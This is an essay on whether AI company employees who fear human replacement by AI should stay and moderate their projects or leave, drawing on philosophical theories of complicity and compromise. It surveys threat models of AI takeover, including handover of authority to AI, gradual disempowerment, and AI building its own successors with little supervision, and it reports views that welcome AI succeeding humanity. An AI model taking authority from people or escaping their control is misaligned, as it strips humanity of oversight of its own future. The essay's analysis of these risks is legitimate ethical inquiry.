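# Staying inside a dangerous AI project to moderate it: compromise or complicity?

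## Who faces the choice between staying and leaving?

Some people who build advanced AI believe it could lead to human replacement, in which AI systems take humanity's place because people either die out or permanently lose control of the future. Some also believe their companies' leaders accept this outcome or are at least willing to risk it. These employees can stay and try to make the project less harmful, or leave and oppose it. Officials under bad governments and scientists on weapons programmes have faced similar choices, which philosophers discuss under the headings of complicity, compromise and dirty hands.

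Evan Hubinger is a safety lead at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In September 2026 he wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He thought it deeply unclear whether society is mature enough to handle it, but said he deeply believes humanity can prevail. A researcher on a team like Hubinger's might think that human replacement would be a catastrophe however well the machines behaved afterwards. That researcher's work might make the catastrophe less likely, but it would also serve a company whose product could cause it.

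Such a researcher is an insider, someone the project employs. A leaver has quit the project over its dangers, and an outside critic opposes it but has never worked there.

In autumn 2026, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", or SURA, became a slogan for leaving. Vitalik (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains in *Contra Scott on SURA* that employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should stop working there at once and take their concerns to the media and to governments. Scott Alexander, an influential Silicon Valley essayist, opposes this strategy because he wants to keep open a fallback called "plan C", in which the more careful companies race to build dangerously powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Vitalik thinks this is functionally what the industry's openly domineering voices want too,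 since both amount to saying "we are the good guys, so we should hurry". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the two camps are closer in practice than they sound. But Mowshowitz argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

### What it can mean to accept replacement

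Whether there is such a reason depends partly on what the leaders want, and "accepting replacement" can cover three quite different attitudes.

A few people welcome the prospect of AI succeeding humanity. The best-known public defender of this view is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning, the method of training an AI system through rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Sutton argued that AI systems will succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. The evidence that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, holds a similar view comes from other people. In the book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls Page arguing with Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk tells much the same story, and adds that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with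 humans. Musk's version should be treated with some caution, because Musk later helped to found OpenAI as a rival to Google. Musk may also have moved closer to Page's view since then. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes Musk's remark that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every field, travelling out among the stars would be "a great success condition" for humanity as a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main one. Teslo, a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, had overheard people there say that humans could acceptably disappear if something better took their place, but judged the position uncommon.

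Accepting the risk of replacement for other gains is a different attitude, and probably a much more common one among people who run AI companies. Such a leader wants the cures and the economic growth, doesn't want anyone to die, and goes ahead despite the danger. Amodei's essay fits this description. So does Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which continues to build increasingly autonomous systems even though he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that they could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

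Others favour a handover, a deliberate and perhaps gradual transfer of decision-making authority from people to AI systems. They want humanity to survive, and may devote their careers to that, but they don't expect or want it to stay in charge. On Teslo's reading, Alexander leans this way. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it reliably had the values they intended, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. The usual argument starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the machine drives more safely than you do, insisting on driving yourself looks irrational, and the same reasoning might later apply to medicine or disaster prevention, and eventually to government.

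Many people who talk about handover are resigned to it rather than keen on it. A builder at one of the big AI companies told Teslo that they didn't prefer rule by an AI, but that it was the only outcome they could see once superintelligence exists, and much better than everyone dying. Handover could also happen without anyone choosing it or any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. That need goes away as AI systems become more competitive than people at work and decision-making. Organisations that insist on keeping humans involved lose out to those that don't, and the winners use their money to shape policy and opinion in favour of further replacement.

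These differences matter in practice for an insider. A researcher whose leaders merely run the risk shares their goal but disagrees about how much danger is tolerable, and better evidence about the danger might change the leaders' minds. Leaders who favour handover may gladly fund the same researcher's safety work, because they need trustworthy AI for a purpose the researcher rejects. Leaders who welcome succession leave the researcher very little to bargain over, except perhaps how it happens.

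### The handover dispute of November 2026

Finding out which attitude your own leaders hold is not easy, as a public row in November 2026 showed.

In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will inevitably displace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people hold this view because the outcome seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball despises the view. Ball's main evidence against it was that unemployment is far lower than someone who held the view five or ten years ago would have predicted if told what AI can do today. This seems to be weak evidence about the future, since jobs could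 hold up for years and then disappear. Ball conceded this, saying that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, many of liberalism's basic tenets may have to go. On 18 November OpenAI published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own.

Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined in. An Anthropic employee had just announced a proof, worked out with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Wang took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving, and wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) reports that, in the same post, Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than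 people. Wang also complained that the industry lazily assumes that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely, when "there is much more at stake" (IANS, *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and said that curing cancer in exchange for all future agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

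On 25 November the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) tied these remarks to Anthropic. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions who described a consensus among some Anthropic employees in favour of a safe handover. These employees expected people to give superintelligent AI authority over their affairs, and thought this would often be the right choice. Mills also reported that Amodei had said in a February interview that where lives and safety are at stake "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that he had floated an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people in a 2024 essay. Mills noted that Amodei had also spoken of many cases where humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude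 not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered the same day, and called it "absurd" to attribute to him the view that people should surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it complete tasks. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that giving AI the government of society is "a terrible idea", because AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes even where AI would be more efficient. His view was mixed on letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a program from start to finish. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him saying that such automation "is clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He would still accept limits on it, for instance to protect jobs, or to stop AI from building its own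 successors with too little supervision. According to *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he added that people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand them, and that no single actor should decide these questions.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same products as everyone else. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed about the slogans. Axios stood by its story.

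Amodei's denial is fairly credible as an account of his own position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that it matched Amodei's other public statements, and called the Axios framing uncharitable because everyone who uses an AI agent already hands it some decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disagrees, and thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address the earlier remarks. There is less evidence about the employees' views. The sources are anonymous, and a consensus "among some employees" could mean thirty people or a thousand. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but that is one writer's impression, not a survey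 result. Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic as a safety researcher in 2024, has publicly disavowed the silent consensus.

The distinction between governing and completing tasks is less reliable than the denial. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a society can automate one task after another, each for a good reason, and end up with nobody governing in any meaningful sense. The most important task here is AI research itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he did not say where the line should fall. The Straits Times reported his statement alongside a figure from the company's stock market filing, which said Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. An insider would learn more from where the company draws that line than from anything its chief executive, or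 a rival's, has posted about human agency. Mowshowitz suspects that none of the companies has a plan, and that most of their leaders know handover is unwanted but have nothing better to offer.

### What an insider could try to moderate

If there is no settled plan, an insider may still be able to influence the project's timing, its safeguards, the public's consent to it, the protections humans keep, or the values of whatever succeeds them.

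Timing is the most obvious thing for insiders to try to moderate. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a single company stop its capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resume training if nobody else follows. Insiders can argue for this kind of stop without leaving, unlike the individual resignation that Vitalik has in mind. They can also push for safeguards, such as tests before release, security against theft, and systems that monitor what AI agents do. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, whose proposal Mowshowitz discusses, hopes that monitoring and well-aligned AI systems can together keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. But Barak thinks this will fail on the current path, and he doesn't know a good way to cap the rate of progress.

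Consent depends on whether the people whose future is at stake get a say. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that Amodei's appeal to democracy is inconsistent with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for this and nobody would. An insider can't hold a referendum, but could press the company to tell governments how much of its research it has automated, a disclosure that the safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to demand. The protections humans keep would include legal rights, income, and some power to reverse decisions. The successor's values would determine whether AI systems in charge cared about people at all.

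These aims can conflict. Plan C gives up delay now to gain time for safeguards later. The worst conflict is between preventing replacement and improving the successor. The case for handover depends on the AI being benevolent, so a researcher who makes AI systems kinder and more trustworthy also strengthens that case, even if they don't want to. The builder Teslo met was ready to settle for AI rule because the alternative was death, and more people will settle for it if it looks gentler.

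Suppose, for illustration, that giving the successor better values would halve the harm of replacement but raise its probability from 20% to 30%, because people would resist it less. Expected harm would then fall by a quarter. If the probability rose to 50% instead, expected harm would rise by a quarter. Our researcher thinks replacement would be a catastrophe however well the machines behave. On that view, better values don't reduce the harm, so any increase in the probability makes things worse. Someone who thinks replacement is coming anyway will find work on the successor's values far more attractive, which is one reason the sense of inevitability that Ball complains about matters so much.

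### What different jobs contribute

Which of these things an insider can affect depends a good deal on the job.

People in capability roles make AI systems more powerful by designing training runs, improving algorithms and building computing infrastructure. They contribute most directly to the danger. Timing is the easiest thing for them to moderate, by arguing for a slower pace or withholding their labour. People in safety roles do research, testing, security and policy work meant to lower AI's risks. They have the best access to safeguards and to the values a model acquires in training.

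Policy staff deal with governments, write company rules, or think about institutions, so they come closest to questions of consent and human protections. One example is Ball's team at OpenAI. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) says the team's overarching question is how to restructure a free society to preserve individual rights and agency. But a policy job can equally consist of lobbying against regulation, which isn't safety work, whatever the department is called. Support roles cover recruitment, finance, law, communications, office management and much of sales. These employees rarely work on models, but the company couldn't run without them, and a lawyer or press officer may know more about the leaders' intentions than most engineers.

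The borders between roles are blurry. Irving would move capability staff to product work during a pause, reasonably judging that selling an existing model is less dangerous than training a stronger one. But product work also funds the next training run. And an employee's influence doesn't always match their job description. More than two dozen sources told Axios about discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI in which staff had begun to ask whether some internal models could ever be safely released.

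### Complicity, compromise and dirty hands

Complicity is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong committed mainly by another person or organization, called the principal wrongdoer. In a bank robbery, the robber is the principal wrongdoer, and the driver who knowingly waits outside is complicit. If building AI that may replace humanity is wrong, the principal wrongdoer is presumably the company or the people who direct it. It is an open question how much of the responsibility a safety researcher or an accountant shares.

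A compromise is an agreement in which each side gives up something it thinks it should have, and here what they give up has moral weight. For example, a researcher might agree to keep working, and to keep certain objections out of the press, in exchange for an extra month of testing before each release. A researcher who stays and gets nothing in return has not made a compromise in this sense, even if it feels like one.

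A person has dirty hands when they do wrong by doing what is, all things considered, right. The standard examples come from politics, such as a minister who lies to the public to prevent a war. The minister chose correctly but still wronged the people who heard the lie. Similarly, an insider who stays might be right to do so, because leaving would make things worse, and still be answerable to everyone the project puts at risk without asking them.

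## When does working for the project make someone complicit?

A large AI company can nearly always build its next model without any one employee. If that model later led to human replacement, the engineer who tuned its training run and the researcher who tested it could both say, perhaps correctly, that the replacement would have happened without them. Philosophers disagree about whether that would clear them of complicity.

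### Taking part and making a difference

Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher at Berkeley, argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a wrong are accountable for what the group does together, however little difference they made themselves. Kutz calls this the "Complicity Principle". Collins and de Haan (2021) explain the reasoning in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*. Someone who acts alone is the sole author of the result, which requires a causal link between their intention and what happened. Someone who acts with others is one of several people who can truthfully say "we did it", and for that it's enough to have aimed at the shared result. But Kutz doesn't hold members accountable for things a colleague does outside any plausible version of the shared goal, or for side effects that nobody could reasonably have expected.

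Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, uses criminal cases to argue that someone can be complicit in a harm without helping to cause it. A New Zealander named Larkin overheard some men at a party planning to rob a liquor store, and went to stand watch outside without telling them. The burglary was already over when he arrived, so the court would not convict him as an accomplice to it. But Kutz thinks that if Larkin had come on time he would have been one, even if the burglars didn't know he was there and his watching changed nothing. He thinks the same of someone who gives two killers a spare rifle in case theirs jam, even if they never do. For Kutz, it is enough that the help could have made a difference. He thinks actual causation matters only when we choose the general rules, because the kinds of help worth forbidding are those that tend to make harm more likely.

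Kutz was mainly interested in the US government lawyers who wrote memoranda after 2001 arguing that the laws against torture left interrogators free to treat terrorism suspects as they saw fit. Many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign off. They made it easier to carry out a policy that other people had made, and gave it political cover. Kutz doesn't think this excuses them. A lawyer or policy specialist who approves a model release that the company's leaders have already decided on is in a similar position.

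The main opposing view comes from the Oxford legal philosopher John Gardner in *Complicity and causality* (2007). Gardner begins with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a decent person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can refuse to let it come through them. He concludes that a wrong can't come through someone who contributed nothing to it. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so by affecting what principals do. If you pay a hitman to kill an enemy, you cause the death, but the hitman is the killer and you are the accomplice. Lending a burglar tools makes you complicit if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar could have got in another way. If your help has no effect on anyone, you may have done something wrong, but you aren't complicit.

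On Gardner's view, then, an engineer is complicit in building a dangerous model if their code goes into it, but not if nobody uses the code. Gardner also thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can be a way of contributing to it. He holds that preventing wrongdoing is everyone's concern, whoever the wrongdoer is, and that people should usually concentrate on their own conduct mainly because they can control it best. A safety researcher who could block a dangerous release is unusually well placed to control someone else's conduct, so resigning wouldn't automatically free that researcher from complicity.

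Kutz's principle seems too blunt for a company of thousands of people. Collins and de Haan reject his justification that the group's act expresses each member's will, because members' attitudes seldom match closely enough for that. They add that the principle holds a looter who runs ahead shouting that the street is there for the taking no more responsible than one who slips into a shop that others have broken open. They would hold members responsible for more of what the group does the more they share intentions, influence each other, and know what the others are doing. A dozen people who planned a training run together might each answer for most of it, while an accountant would answer for little beyond the accounts. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013) raises the more basic objection that when we hold someone to account for an event, we assume that their actions or intentions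 help explain why it happened.

Lawson (2013) goes further than Kutz, arguing in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* that knowing participation is enough for blame, whether or not the person actually contributes anything. On this view, an engineer who knows what the company is doing would be to blame even if they are only there for the salary.

The bigger difficulty for this topic, as Luban (2021) observes in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, is that Kutz's book doesn't deal with people who join a wrongful enterprise to make it less wrongful. A safety researcher can be truthfully described both as helping to build dangerous AI and as helping to make AI less dangerous. Kutz's principle makes the researcher accountable for the whole outcome under the first description, but it isn't clear that the principle applies at all under the second. An account in which complicity comes in degrees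 would be more useful.

### Four things that make complicity worse

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give the best-known account of this kind in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They had in mind cases such as the Rwandan refugee camps, where aid organisations found themselves helping the perpetrators of genocide who controlled the camps. Slim (2014), reviewing the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, thought it would be useful well beyond humanitarian work.

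Lepora and Goodin set a low bar for complicity. You are complicit if you contribute voluntarily, you know or should know that you are contributing, and you know or should know that what you are contributing to is wrong. You needn't want the wrong to happen. Their example is a doctor who takes a large sum to prescribe sedatives to a woman, knowing that she will secretly drug her husband with them so that she can see her lover. The doctor would be delighted if the woman lost the prescription and had to come back and pay again, but is complicit anyway. This definition also covers almost anyone who works at an AI company and has good reason to think that what it is doing is wrong. Such a person has "a case to answer", but may be able to answer it perfectly well.

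Lepora and Goodin write in a précis of the book that the contribution can be potential as well as actual. A back-up assassin whose gun is never needed is complicit, because the first gun might have jammed. Their position falls between Gardner's and Kutz's.

People whose own acts make up part of the wrong are co-principals, whom Lepora and Goodin consider worse than accomplices. The executives who order a reckless training run would presumably be co-principals. Engineers are harder to classify. An engineer who carries out the run helps to bring about the wrong if the wrong is human replacement, but performs part of it if the wrong is the reckless run itself. Lepora and Goodin discuss a similar case of two scientists, one who helps to plan a nuclear bomb and one who does a technical job on it purely for pay, and call both complicit. Calling the engineer complicit too would be more lenient than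 calling the engineer a co-principal.

For accomplices, they say that blame depends on four factors.

The first factor is how bad the wrong is. Lepora and Goodin separate this from how blameworthy the main wrongdoer is. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman. The killing is a worse act than the threat, but Jim acts under duress, so Sam deserves more of the blame. The good faith of a company's leaders therefore doesn't excuse an insider. If the leaders sincerely believe that the project is safe, they may be less to blame, but the harm the insider contributes to would be just as great.

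The next factor is responsibility, which depends on whether someone acts voluntarily, knows they are contributing, and knows the project is wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, the person isn't to blame, as with a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint. Engineers with offers from three other companies have a lot of freedom to leave, while those who would have to leave the country if they lost their job might have somewhat less. Ignorance reduces blame only if it is innocent. Lepora and Goodin ask what the person could and should have found out, so an engineer can't reduce the blame by avoiding the company's own risk reports.

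Contribution means, roughly, the share of the wrong's badness that you cause, as Brock (2016) explains in *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation*. Lepora and Goodin break it down into several parts, of which three matter most for AI companies:

- Centrality is the share of the ways the wrong could happen, weighted by their probability, in which your act is necessary. Suppose that a company that does reach a dangerous model will get there by one of three routes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that an engineer's algorithm is indispensable only on the 30% route. Its centrality is 0.3.
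- Proximity depends on how much still has to happen between your act and the wrong. Basic research that ten other people must build on is less proximate than switching on the finished system.
- Reversibility is whether anyone can undo what you did. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't get them back.

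The other parts are timing, any role in the planning, and how closely the accomplice adjusts to what the principal does. A small contribution still counts when many other people contribute. Lepora and Goodin consider the hundreds of aircraft that bombed Dresden. They point out that in an ordinary bombing raid each pilot usually kills some people whom nobody else's bombs would have killed, even though each pilot's share of the deaths can look too small to matter.

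The last factor is shared purpose, the extent to which the accomplice wants what the wrongdoer wants and acts for that reason. It also comes in degrees, and people usually have several purposes at once.

### The formula

Lepora and Goodin express blame as a function of the four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary, gives the function as an equation, which in words is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

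The version in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* fits what Lepora and Goodin write elsewhere. A responsibility of zero removes both terms, as they say it should. They also multiply contribution by badness in a passage Brock quotes about a postman who delivered mail for the Nazis. The postman contributed very little to the Holocaust, but the Holocaust was so terrible that his blame might still be quite high.

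Three imaginary employees, with numbers invented for illustration, show how the equation works. Every factor runs from 0 to 1. The wrong is human replacement, and badness and responsibility are both set to 1, so total blame can reach 2.

An engineer who runs large training jobs and doesn't care either way about replacement has a contribution of 0.4 and a shared purpose of 0, for a score of 0.4. A manager who welcomes replacement but achieves little has a contribution of 0.05 and a shared purpose of 0.8, for a score of 0.85. A safety researcher who opposes replacement but whose work helps the company a bit, for example by making its models easier to sell, has a contribution of 0.1 and a shared purpose of 0, for a score of 0.1.

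### Should purpose count for so much?

Surprisingly, the manager's blame score is more than twice the engineer's, even though the engineer did eight times as much to bring about replacement.

This view has some merit. Most of us would think worse of a prison guard who enjoys the prisoners' suffering than of one who is merely bored, even if the enjoyment makes no difference to the prisoners. A manager who hopes for replacement may also do more to bring it about when the chance comes. But that is a reason to expect a larger contribution later, which will count under the contribution factor when it happens.

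The equation gives stranger results if you apply it mechanically. A member of the public who welcomes replacement but does nothing to bring it about has a contribution of 0 and a shared purpose of 0.8, and so seems to score 0.8. Lepora and Goodin avoid this because they don't count someone who contributes nothing as complicit. But if the same person takes a job at the company and makes even a small contribution, such as fixing a printer, their blame jumps from nothing to slightly over 0.8.

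The equation also multiplies contribution, but not purpose, by badness. Wholeheartedly sharing a shoplifter's purpose therefore adds as much blame as wholeheartedly sharing the purpose of someone who wants to end humanity, which is hard to defend. An obvious fix is to multiply purpose by badness too. This wouldn't change the three scores above, since badness is 1 in all of them, but it matters a good deal once replacement is only a possibility.

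The purpose also has to be *shared* with the principal wrongdoer, and most AI executives don't seem to want replacement. If they merely accept the risk of it for the sake of cures and growth, then a manager who longs for the end of humanity doesn't share their purpose, while an engineer who is excited about the cures does. Lepora and Goodin can't mean this, since they are concerned with wrongful purposes and curing cancer isn't wrongful. The wrongful part of the leaders' plan is their willingness to risk everyone's lives. A safety researcher who wants the company to win the race, and thinks the risk worth taking, may therefore deserve a shared purpose score of 0.5 rather than 0. With a contribution of 0.1, the researcher would score 0.6, more than the indifferent engineer. I doubt many people who do safety work think of themselves this way.

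Luban thinks Lepora and Goodin should have considered character, which their formula leaves out. When he applied the formula to two lawyers in Nazi Germany, he found it impossible to judge them without considering their courage and their honesty with themselves. This seems right if the aim is to judge a life. But for someone deciding whether to resign, contribution is a more useful factor than character, because a brave and honest person can make a dangerous project worse.

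### Where does the harm prevented go?

The equation has no term for the good an accomplice does. Suppose our safety researcher raises the chance of replacement by one percentage point by helping the company release models faster, and lowers it by three points by catching failures before release. The equation doesn't justify entering the net effect as a negative contribution and concluding that the researcher deserves negative blame.

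Lepora and Goodin instead count the good and the bad separately, even after deciding which outweighs the other. Luban takes the same view of a Nazi official who helped to draft persecution laws and fought to narrow them. The official's good and bad contributions were both real, and "they don't cancel each other out".

In that case, the reason is that the people the laws still covered got nothing from the exemptions that spared others. The safety researcher's case is different because the same people bear the extra risk and enjoy the protection. Everyone alive gains one point of risk and loses three, so everyone is safer. The argument for keeping separate accounts is therefore weaker here than in most of the cases philosophers discuss.

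I don't think the net benefit removes the researcher's responsibility for the risk added by speeding up releases. A surgeon is supposed to ask before operating, even to save your life, and nobody has asked the public about this trade. A researcher who records only the net gain of two points also has no particular reason to look for a way to catch the failures without speeding up the releases. The benefit and the added risk are both the researcher's own estimates, and the three-point benefit is probably the more flattering one.

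### Complicity in a risk

The scores so far treat replacement as certain. In reality it may never happen, and an insider who stays is contributing to a risk.

On Gardner's view, nobody can be an accomplice to a replacement that doesn't take place. But the insider could still be complicit in exposing people to a serious danger, which can be a wrong in itself. If you give your car keys to a drunk friend who gets home safely, you were complicit in endangering everyone on the road, though not in a death. Lepora and Goodin instead judge a contribution by what the person could and should have expected at the time, whether or not the wrong then occurs. Otherwise, people couldn't use moral judgments to decide what to do.

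The simplest way to include risk in the equation is to multiply the badness of replacement by its probability. If the probability is 10%, badness falls from 1 to 0.1. The table shows the effect on the three scores, first under the original equation and then under the repaired version, which multiplies purpose by badness.

| Employee | Replacement certain | 10% risk, original equation | 10% risk, with the repair |
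|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Indifferent engineer | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Manager who welcomes replacement | 0.85 | 0.805 | 0.085 |
| Safety researcher who opposes it | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With the original equation, the manager now has about twenty times the engineer's blame, up from about twice. The risk is smaller, and so is the engineer's share of it, but the manager's hopes still count in full. The repair brings the ratio back to about two. Anyone who uses the equation for risks should probably make this repair, or else drop the purpose term and judge people's hopes separately.

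You also risk counting the same uncertainty twice. Lepora and Goodin lower a person's contribution when many chances and choices still lie between the act and the wrong. Those chances are part of why replacement is only 10% likely. If you reduce the badness to a tenth because the catastrophe may not happen, and then reduce the engineer's contribution to a tenth for the same reason, you have cut the blame to a hundredth. It's safer to estimate the probability once, and then ask how much the engineer changes it.

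Small scores can also mislead because a scale from 0 to 1, though convenient for comparing three colleagues, hides how large the wrong is. If replacement meant extinction, a 1% chance of it would amount to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Someone responsible for only a millionth of that risk would still be responsible for 80 expected deaths. Like the Nazi postman, an office worker at an AI company may contribute almost nothing to the project, but even a tiny share of the responsibility can be serious when the possible harm is everyone's death.

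Much then depends on the probability of catastrophe, and insiders disagree widely about it. An engineer who puts it at one in ten thousand isn't knowingly taking as grave a risk as a colleague who puts it at one in five. But the standard is what the engineer should have believed after a reasonable effort to find out, and someone who helps to build these systems has more opportunity to find out than nearly anyone else. Safety researchers tend to know the most and to be the most worried, so they can't plead ignorance.

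### Complicit and still right

The equation measures *pro tanto* blame, which is blame as far as this one consideration goes. Other considerations can outweigh it, so some complicity is a case of dirty hands. Lepora and Goodin think this can happen when contributing to a wrong is the only way to achieve some greater good. Their example is Oskar Schindler, who made armaments for the Nazi regime and employed more than 1,200 Jewish workers whom the regime would otherwise have sent to concentration camps. He was complicit, but they think he did the right thing.

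So the safety researcher can't decide whether to stay from the 0.1 alone. As Brock points out, a complete assessment also has to consider the alternatives. The 0.1 looks justified if staying would lower the risk by two points overall and the researcher could do nothing useful elsewhere, but it is hard to defend if the researcher could lower the risk by five points by working for a regulator.

Staying in such a case would be justified, not merely excused. A review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that people deciding whether to become accomplices want to know whether they ought to do it, not whether others will forgive them. An insider who says "I had a mortgage" is offering an excuse, while one who says "the model was safer because I was there" is offering a justification, though it may be false.

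In *Complicity and torture* (2017), the philosopher Henry Shue broadly accepts this part of the book, including the claim that people can sometimes be right to contribute to a wrong whose purpose they don't share. But he objects to Lepora and Goodin's argument that doctors should treat torture victims who ask for treatment, even if this makes the doctors complicit in the torture. Shue argues that torture often aims to reduce its victims to an infantile state, in which they may be unable to make such a decision. In a short reply that shares the book's title, *On complicity and compromise* (2016), Lepora and Goodin accept that this may be true but deny that it would justify refusing treatment. They argue that turning victims away as incompetent would abandon them and might reinforce the torturers' message that they are helpless children, in which case the refusal could also be a form of complicity.

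The AI insider has a worse problem with consent than the doctor. A prisoner can at least ask for help, whereas the eight billion people whom an AI company puts at risk have never asked the safety researcher to stay, and most don't know the researcher exists. The researcher can try to work out what they would want. It's quite possible that they would want someone careful working on the project, but they might also want it shut down.

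## Are some compromises with its leaders always wrong?

In Lepora and Goodin's equation, a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of blame, so the equation can't by itself show that an insider should leave. But some philosophers think no benefit can justify certain agreements. If they are right, an insider whose leaders accept the replacement of humans needs to know whether the terms of the job amount to such an agreement.

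### What makes an agreement a compromise

Lepora and Goodin reserve the word "compromise" for disputes over principle, so two people who haggle over a used car and agree on a price have only made a deal. In a compromise, each side accepts less than its principles require because it expects to do better that way than by holding out.

They distinguish three forms of compromise. A safety researcher might think the company shouldn't release a new model at all, while its leaders want to sell it to everyone next week. In a substitution compromise, the two sides settle on something neither originally wanted, such as releasing the model to a few dozen vetted customers. In an intersection compromise, they do only what both already favour. Both want to stop spies from stealing the model, so the researcher works only on security. In a conjunction compromise, each side gets something that the other objects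 to. The researcher helps to prepare the release, and the company pays for a year of research that its leaders consider a waste of money.

Conjunction compromises involve the most complicity, because the researcher takes part in what they think is wrong. Many safety jobs probably have this form, even if nobody spelled out the terms.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit also separates mere deals from real compromises in his Stanford lectures, *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace* (Margalit, 2005). In his example, Abraham would pay up to 450 shekels for a burial plot, Ephron would take anything above 200, and they agree on 400. Margalit calls this a compromise only in an "anemic" sense. In a clear case of real compromise, both sides make concessions to break a deadlock, neither coerces the other, and each recognises that the other has a legitimate point of view.

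A salary negotiation is an anemic compromise, but an agreement to stay silent about a release in exchange for more testing could be a full-blooded one. The recognition may matter more to the leaders than the silence, because when a respected safety researcher reaches an agreement with them, other people will reasonably infer that a careful person can live with their position.

### Agreements that must never be made

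Margalit defends many unpleasant compromises because he thinks peace can sometimes take priority over justice. But he rejects what he calls rotten compromises, which establish or maintain "a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation as its permanent features". By cruelty he means deliberately causing pain and distress, and by humiliation, treating human beings as nonhuman. The people who suffer usually have no part in the agreement.

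Margalit singles out these two evils because he thinks morality rests on our shared humanity. Most wrongdoers break moral rules, but a regime that treats some people as nonhuman rejects the reason for having them. He calls this "radical evil".

An agreement can be rotten because of who signs it or because of what it contains. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. That agreement was rotten because the other party was Hitler. Margalit thinks a decent German government could have made a respectable argument for the same terms, based on the self-determination of the Germans who lived there. The United States Constitution is the opposite case. Impressive people signed it, but the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison called it "an agreement with hell" because its terms recognised slavery.

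Margalit is less certain than Garrison. He asks whether the framers could have believed in good faith that the union would help end slavery rather than sustain it. He also asks how long that would take, because he rejects any plan that sacrifices a living generation for the sake of later ones. The Constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808, and he thinks those twenty years were about the longest wait his test could allow.

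He says the prohibition holds "come what may", but admits in the lectures that this is an overstatement. People may accept a rotten compromise if, and only if, it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. This is a large exception, but the rule is still stricter than ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, since neither economic growth nor a cure for cancer could justify a rotten compromise.

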